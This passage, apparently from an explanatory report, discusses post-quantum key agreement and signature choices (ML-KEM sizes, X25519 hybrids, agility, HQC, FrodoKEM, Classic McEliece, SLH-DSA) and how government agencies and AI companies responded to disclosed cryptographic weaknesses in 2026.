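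Larger ML-KEM parameters add little overhead for most uses. Agreeing on a key takes 1,568 bytes with ML-KEM-512 and 3,136 with ML-KEM-1024, counting the public key and the reply. Someone loading a web page full of photographs would not notice the difference, but it could matter to a battery-powered sensor or to a protocol that has to fit a public key into a single internet packet. Packets usually hold at most 1,500 bytes, enough for the 1,184-byte key of ML-KEM-768 but not for the 1,568-byte key of ML-KEM-1024.

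The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already made the same choice for the government's most sensitive networks, where it requires ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. But a larger parameter set does not protect against every kind of attack. When researchers found a way to break SIKE, its larger versions were broken along with its smallest. Guarding against that kind of failure requires a second scheme.

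### A hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519

CIRG also encouraged hybrids, which combine two schemes so that the result stays secure as long as either one does. The most common hybrid on the web pairs ML-KEM-768 with X25519, an elliptic-curve method of agreeing on a key.

When a browser connects, it sends a 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key and a 32-byte X25519 value. The server replies with 1,088 bytes for ML-KEM and 32 for X25519. Both sides now share two 256-bit secrets, which they combine to produce the session key. An eavesdropper who recovers one secret still faces 2^256 possibilities for the other.

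| Situation | X25519 | ML-KEM-768 | What the attacker still has to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large quantum computer, and no new weakness in either scheme | holds | holds | both |
| Someone finds an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers | holds | falls | X25519 |
| Someone builds a large quantum computer | falls | holds | ML-KEM |
| Someone builds one and also finds a practical version of Claude's attack | falls | falls | nothing |

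X25519 is in the hybrid mainly because of the second row. Once a large quantum computer exists, ML-KEM has to protect messages by itself, including those recorded earlier. Both algorithms now protect a conversation recorded in 2026, but only ML-KEM will protect it from an attacker who gets a quantum computer in 2036.

CIRG asked for schemes with different mathematical foundations. To address the worry about structured lattices, both schemes in a pair would have to withstand a quantum computer. ML-KEM could be paired with a code-based scheme or one that uses unstructured lattices. Few people do this because these alternatives add thousands of bytes, while X25519 adds 32 in each direction.

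Government buyers often require NIST validation of a product's cryptography, which could have discouraged companies from combining schemes. NIST confirmed in October that hybrid key exchange can be validated, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*.

### Systems that can change schemes quickly

CIRG recommended cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one scheme with another without rebuilding the rest of the system, because nobody can say which scheme will need replacing. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its readers the same advice. *Considerations for Achieving Cryptographic Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had covered the subject for NIST a year before Claude's result.

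In web connections, the browser already lists the key-agreement methods it supports, the server picks one, and an operator can retire a method by taking it off the list. A car or an industrial controller might have to rely on one signature scheme for 20 years if the manufacturer fixed its signature-checking code in a chip that no update can alter.

When both sides of a connection support several methods, an attacker may try to trick them into picking the weakest. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, guards against this by having the server sign a record of the whole negotiation. Besides adding new methods, operators have to remove old ones.

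Agility, the ability to switch algorithms quickly, can't protect data that has already been recorded. If someone breaks ML-KEM in 2034, an agile company can protect its messages from that week onwards, but anyone who recorded its earlier messages can read those sent under ML-KEM alone. A hybrid of two quantum-resistant schemes therefore protects secrets that must be kept for decades better than the ability to switch later. Being able to switch in time is usually enough for signatures.

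### Standards built on other mathematics

CIRG addressed its most strongly worded recommendation to NIST and similar bodies, urging them to prioritise standardising public-key schemes with a variety of designs, "even at some cost in efficiency". The need is greatest for key agreement, because NIST already has a hash-based standard for signatures, SLH-DSA.

The alternatives for key agreement are all bulkier. The table gives the smallest version of each.

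| Scheme | Mathematical basis | Public key, bytes | Reply, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | structured lattices | 800 | 768 |
| HQC | error-correcting codes | about 2,200 | about 4,450 |
| FrodoKEM | unstructured lattices | 9,616 | about 9,700 |
| Classic McEliece | error-correcting codes | 261,120 | 96 |

NIST chose HQC in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM and said it expected to finish the standard in 2027. HQC's security depends on how hard it is to correct errors in a random-looking code, a problem people have studied since the 1970s. HQC needs about four times as many bytes per connection as ML-KEM-512, which most websites could handle.

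HQC keeps its size moderate by building each large block of numbers from a single list, much as ML-KEM does. Claude's theorem doesn't apply to HQC, and nobody has published a comparable attack on it. But anyone who now distrusts repeating blocks in general would find them in HQC too.

FrodoKEM has no such blocks, so it is the most direct answer to the worry about structure, but it uses about 12 times as many bytes as ML-KEM-512. It is still a lattice scheme, so a better general method of finding short vectors would weaken both it and ML-KEM. A hybrid of ML-KEM and FrodoKEM would guard against attacks on the block structure, and a hybrid of ML-KEM and HQC would guard against attacks on lattices of any kind. Germany's cybersecurity agency has for years recommended FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece to users who put caution ahead of size.

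Classic McEliece, whose original form dates from 1978, has the best record of surviving attack of any scheme in the table. Its public key is too large to send with every web connection, but the scheme is practical where two parties can store each other's keys. According to Keyfactor, Ghoshal, Ishai, Jain and Sun showed in August 2026 that an ordinary computer can tell a Classic McEliece public key from random data in quasi-polynomial time. This is much easier than decrypting a message, and Keyfactor saw no immediate consequence for security. Moving to schemes based on other mathematics therefore spreads the risk but does not remove it.

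SLH-DSA requires the least trust because it needs only a good hash function, which other signature schemes need too. Its public keys can be as small as 32 bytes, but its signatures are long. Mothukuri and Parizi give a range of 17 to 50 kilobytes, which fits the versions designed for fast signing. A slower version has signatures of 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA-44.

A web connection typically carries about five signatures and two public keys, because the website's certificate comes with others that vouch for it. These total 14,724 bytes with ML-DSA-44 and 39,344 with the smallest SLH-DSA, an increase that would slow many page loads. A company that signs one software update a month would hardly notice the difference, so software signing is a sensible place to use SLH-DSA first, especially for devices whose signature scheme nobody can change afterwards.

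### "Do nothing" and "hurry up"

Ryan told people already using ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA, "Right now, do nothing." He thought they were more likely to lose confidential data by rushing to change keys or settings and making a mistake than by leaving their systems alone.

An administrator who reads an alarming headline might turn off ML-KEM, leaving every connection protected by X25519 alone. This would make the data easier for a future quantum computer to read. Someone who rushed to install an unfamiliar replacement could introduce a programming error that an attacker could exploit without a quantum computer.

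Ryan's advice doesn't conflict with CIRG's advice to continue the transition. Ryan was mostly addressing users who have already switched, while CIRG was mostly addressing those who still depend on RSA and elliptic curves. CIRG's advice about security levels is also for organisations adopting the standards, so it gives a company already running ML-KEM-768 no reason to replace it this week. Ryan also wants users to prepare for a later change of key size or algorithm, much like CIRG's call for agility.

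CIRG and Ryan came closest to disagreeing about organisations that had planned to adopt the standards but hadn't started. CIRG told them to carry on. Ryan told them to watch for guidance from experts and standards bodies, which he expected to take weeks or months, and noted that NIST had not yet commented. Two days later, NIST said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security" of its post-quantum standards, which removes most of the reason to wait.

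In its statement, NIST also asked for "both urgency and care" and said organisations should begin with their most critical and high-risk systems. A company can follow both this advice and Ryan's warning by starting its inventory immediately and testing each change before making it.

### Governments and the second discovery

Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported on 2 December that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had responded to Anthropic's papers by advising organisations to keep to their existing timetables. Later that day the NSA told the owners of US national security systems to speed up their transition immediately, and the NCSC then called for urgent action.

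The lattice papers probably did not cause the NSA's push for quantum-resistant encryption, because the agency was telling everyone to adopt ML-KEM faster, which would be a strange response to bad news about ML-KEM. Many readers thought the papers were the cause. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the push as coming after Anthropic's disclosures about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Chowdhary wrote that those disclosures had contributed to it. Their guess was understandable, since the NSA had said only that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use.

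Martin (2026) reported the correction the next day in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said there was a new and valid discovery about other algorithms that was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

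On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in some older cryptography in a joint statement and confirmed that the US government's announcement had referred to them. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software patch to the same scheme can't remove them. The companies say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rely on different mathematics. Whitehouse's account supports the claim that the discovery is separate from the lattice papers, but the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner, so the account is not fully independent.

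In a joint statement quoted by Otto, the NSA and two other US agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, wanted faster work from organisations with sensitive data or critical systems, but a "measured approach" from most others. The NSA told system owners to list the public-key algorithms they use, decide what to do about equipment they can't update, and move to TLS 1.3. Eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed the guidance on the evening of 2 December.

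Several deadlines now apply. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan in October, before either discovery became public. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the plan's main dates, and *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (KBY Technologies, 2026) gives the British target.

| Date | What should happen |
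|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems |
| 2030 | US federal agencies finish moving key agreement |
| 1 January 2031 | British organisations finish their highest-priority work |
| 2031 | US federal agencies finish moving signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST's rules no longer allow RSA or elliptic curves |

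Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years later. They know what the weaknesses are, so their decision to finish sooner is better evidence of how seriously they take those weaknesses than the reassuring tone of their statement.

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, including X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also suspected an attack that runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would hardly be a significant threat without a quantum computer to run it on. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who said he had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. No government or company has confirmed Valsorda's inference.

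If he is right, the common hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM has already lost some of its value. X25519 is meant to protect users if an ordinary computer can break ML-KEM, and it couldn't do that against an attacker who knew the new method. Only ML-KEM would be secure, years before anyone built a large quantum computer. People who use X25519 alone would be worse off and have even more reason to add ML-KEM, and standards bodies would have more reason to finish HQC.
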